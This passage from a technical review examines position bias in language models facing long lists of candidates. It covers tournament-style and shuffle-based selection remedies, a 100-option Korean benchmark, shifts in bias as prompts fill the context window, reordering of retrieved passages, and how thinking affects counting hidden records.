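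Attention did not predict these choices. With 80 passages, Llama spread its attention fairly evenly over the list and Phi-4-mini gave more to later passages, yet both chose mostly from the front. This is a problem for methods that treat attention as a measure of preference. A rule that puts the best candidate where Phi-4-mini attends most would move it to the end of the list, where the model seldom chooses a passage. AttnRank might avoid this mistake because it uses only the shallowest layer, and Attention Sorting worked on about 166 passages, though with easy distractors.

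### Choosing in rounds or in several orders

The first of Lin and colleagues' two remedies keeps every list short:

1. Split the candidates into small groups.
2. Ask the model to choose one candidate from each group.
3. Put the winners into new groups and repeat until one candidate is left.

With 160 candidates in groups of ten, the first round takes 16 calls and leaves 16 winners. The second round splits these into two groups and takes two calls, and a final call decides between the last two candidates, for a total of 19 calls. The model reads 160 + 16 + 2 = 178 candidates, only 18 more than in a single prompt, but it has to read the question 19 times.

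The second remedy keeps the full list but changes its order:

1. Shuffle the list several times and have the model choose one candidate from each order.
2. Collect the chosen candidates. If the model chose the same one every time, that is the answer.
3. Otherwise, show the chosen candidates in one short final list and let the model decide.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with 160 passages.

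| Method | Accuracy | Calls per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 57.5% | 1 | 2.5 |
| Choosing in rounds | 71.0% | 42 | 6.0 |
| Shuffled orders | 76.5% | 5.8 | 8.7 |

The 42 calls match groups of five (32 + 7 + 2 + 1). Groups of ten need fewer than half as many calls, and in Lin and colleagues' comparison, groups of ten and twenty were generally more accurate than smaller ones. Choosing in rounds takes more calls than shuffling but is faster, partly because the groups within a round can run at the same time. The model also processes only about 200 candidates per question, compared with 800 for five shuffles of the full list.

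Lin and colleagues summarise the gain as roughly 20 points for both methods, on both passages and diagnoses. In this table it is 19 points for shuffling and 13.5 for rounds. The figure for shuffling also needs confirmation. When Lin and colleagues repeated the method over five random seeds, with the same task, model and number of candidates, accuracy averaged 54.4%, which is lower than with the single prompt. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

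Rounds and shuffling fail in different ways. In rounds, a correct answer is eliminated if it loses once. If the model picks the correct answer from its group 95% of the time, that answer survives three rounds 86% of the time. The result can still depend on the original order, which determines which candidates are compared, though sorting them alphabetically beforehand would fix this. With shuffling, the correct answer usually makes the short list, but the model must then pick it over the distractors that also made the list. Adding more shuffles did not consistently improve results on the longest lists.

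Chain of thought raised accuracy, but scores still fell as candidates were added, and the preference for early candidates largely remained. Self-criticism, worked examples and comparing candidates in pairs didn't prevent the drop either. These tests of reasoning used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B.

### Losing accuracy without gaining bias

Some models become less accurate on long lists even though the positions they choose from barely change. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked five models to find the one misspelled or wrongly spaced sentence among 4 to 100 Korean sentences. For each of 30 target sentences at each list length, they drew distractors and positions at random 1,000 times. The last column of the table is the share of a model's answers in the first ten positions minus the share of correct answers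 in those positions.

| Model | Accuracy, 4 options | Accuracy, 100 options | Excess answers in the first ten places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 85.7% | 1.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 2.5 points |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% | 1.5 points |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 92.6% | 21.2% | 52.6 points |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 81.2% | 14.0% | 31.2 points |

Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 26 points and A.X-4.0 lost 32, but neither shifted its answers towards the front of the list, and A.X-4.0 leaned slightly towards the back. Averaging over orders would probably recover little for these two models. The last two models mostly chose options near the top of the list regardless of content. One model's name suggests that it was thinking, but Lee and Son don't say whether thinking was on, and the models had to answer with a single number.

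The same experiment suggests that a long list causes position bias mainly by making the choice hard. With 100 options and distractors of every difficulty, the excess in the first ten places was 52.6 points for HyperCLOVAX-Think and 31.2 for EXAONE. When Lee and Son used only simple sentences as distractors, again with 100 options, it fell to 9.1 and 1.9 points. Part of the drop is arithmetic, because a model that is usually right has to answer wherever the correct option is. But when the excess is divided by the share of wrong answers, it still falls considerably, from about 67 to 45 points for HyperCLOVAX-Think and from about 36 to 7 for EXAONE.

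Padding the prompts to several thousand tokens changed little for the Gemini models and A.X-4.0. But with simple distractors, adding English prose to the Korean prompt cut HyperCLOVAX-Think's accuracy by 48 points in the worse of two placements, so extra text does hurt some models, at least when it is in another language.

A long list doesn't have to produce a position preference. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), models and people chose songs from a randomly ordered list of 48, and most of the models chose almost evenly across positions, more evenly than the people did. This agrees with Liu, Go and colleagues' tests on up to 151 options, where flip rates didn't rise steadily as the list grew.

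### When the prompt fills the window

Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, studied the third quantity, the share of the window in use. They tested six models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, filling between 6 and 100% of each. They placed a few relevant statements, such as "Julie is younger than Julian" and "Samantha is younger than Julie", at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text. In separate questions, they asked the models for a stated fact and for a conclusion, here that Samantha is younger than Julian.

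When the input filled up to about half of the context window, accuracy followed the familiar U-shape. With longer inputs, the start lost its advantage, and for stated facts, accuracy was lower there than in the middle. The end kept its advantage, so accuracy rose towards the end of the prompt. The trend was similar in models whose windows differed sixteenfold in size, which suggests that the share of the window filled matters more than the number of tokens. Veseli and colleagues propose that this happens because models train mostly on short texts, where the start is more useful, but they didn't test this.

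Most of the position bias arose when models were finding the facts. On questions that required a conclusion, accuracy varied much less with position when the model had correctly answered the matching question about a stated fact, and for some models it hardly varied at all. This supports methods that help the model find the evidence before it draws a conclusion.

Position bias can't depend only on how much of the context window the prompt fills. In Zehle and Aßenmacher's tests, 100 passages filled only about an eighth of Llama-3.1-8B's window, yet its accuracy already rose steadily as the gold passage moved from first to last. Having many competing passages may make a model worse at using the start of the prompt well before the window is half full.

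The shift matters for any remedy tuned at one length. The rule that puts the best passages at both ends places the best one first, which is the worst position in a nearly full window. Putting the most relevant passage last is safer, because the end keeps its advantage at every length. AttnRank's attention profile and the scaling factors chosen for each layer both come from sample prompts, so a developer should measure them again when prompts become much longer. Pos2Distill trains a model to copy the answers it gave when the gold passage came first, and those answers would be poor examples in a nearly full window. Methods that measure the bias afresh for each prompt, or hide the order entirely, should be less affected. Veseli and colleagues didn't test any remedies, so these are predictions.

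### Reordering pays off on longer lists

*Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* compared the both-ends order with ordinary search order as the number of retrieved passages grew. It used two search programs, two sets of questions and two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Nemo-12B. The both-ends order was consistently better with many passages, but the difference was negligible with few, which agrees with Cuconasu and colleagues' results for five and ten passages. The paper plots the gains but doesn't give exact numbers.

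Search order and the both-ends rule both put the best passage first and differ only in the rest of the list. With 40 passages, the both-ends rule moves the second-best from 2nd place to 40th and the fourth-best from 4th to 39th, close to the question. The gain may therefore come entirely from the end of the prompt. That would fit the weak start that Veseli and colleagues found, which is relevant here because Gemma-2-9B's window holds only about 40 passages and the longest lists nearly filled it. It would also mean that putting the most relevant passage last would do even better, but the comparison didn't include that order.

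Adding passages did not always improve accuracy. The stronger search program found a passage with the answer within its first 40 results for 90% of questions, against 73% for the weaker one. But with the stronger program, accuracy rose at first as the list grew, then levelled off or dropped sharply, because its distractors were harder to rule out. In a separate test with one gold passage and a growing number of distractors, Gemini 1.5 Pro handled random distractors well but lost accuracy when they came from a search program. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which accuracy fell 10 to 16 points as the list grew from 10 to 100 items, although the longer list almost always contained what the model needed.

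The same researchers also trained Gemma-2-9B on retrieved passages, in lists of 10, 20, 40 or mixed lengths. Training on lists of 40, the most that fit, worked best at every length they tested. A developer who can train at only one length should therefore probably choose the longest.

### Thinking models on long lists

It is still unclear whether thinking models stay stable as the number of passages grows. Li and colleagues always used 20 passages, and no 2026 test appears to have moved a gold passage through lists of increasing length with thinking switched on.

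In the closest test, from *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid 1 to 20 short records in 1,000 to 20,000 tokens of essays and asked models to count them. Because they varied both numbers, they could separate the effect of more items from the effect of more text. When the models answered without thinking, adding records was enough to make them fail. In texts of only 1,000 tokens, median accuracy over 12 comparisons fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and zero with twenty. Thinking raised each model's average accuracy by 28 to 63 points.

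The models' attention shows how. Without thinking, they attend to many records at once when they answer. With thinking, they list the records one by one and attend mainly to the next one each time. That makes large counts manageable, but every step is another chance to miss something. If each step fails independently with probability γ, then for *N* records

accuracy ≈ (1 − γ)ᴺ

With γ at 2%, accuracy is 90% for 5 records and 67% for 20. If longer text doubles γ to 4%, accuracy falls to 82% and 44%, so length lowers accuracy more when there are more records to find. Shan and colleagues saw the combined effect of length and multiple records in practice. With only five records, thinking raised Gemma-4-E4B to 100% in texts of 1,000 tokens but only to 43% in texts of 20,000.

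Allowing even more thinking may not be enough. *LEAPS* (2026), a set of long-text tasks on finding patterns and tracking changes, varied the output limit from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Some scores improved as the limit rose to 16,000 tokens, but models still didn't solve the tasks at the larger limits, and several used all their tokens without answering.

Counting is harder than most searches because one missed record makes the answer wrong. A question with a single gold passage requires finding only that passage, and a thinking model can go back and look again. But the counting test had no passages that could easily be mistaken for the hidden records, whereas a search program's hundredth result may look a lot like its first.
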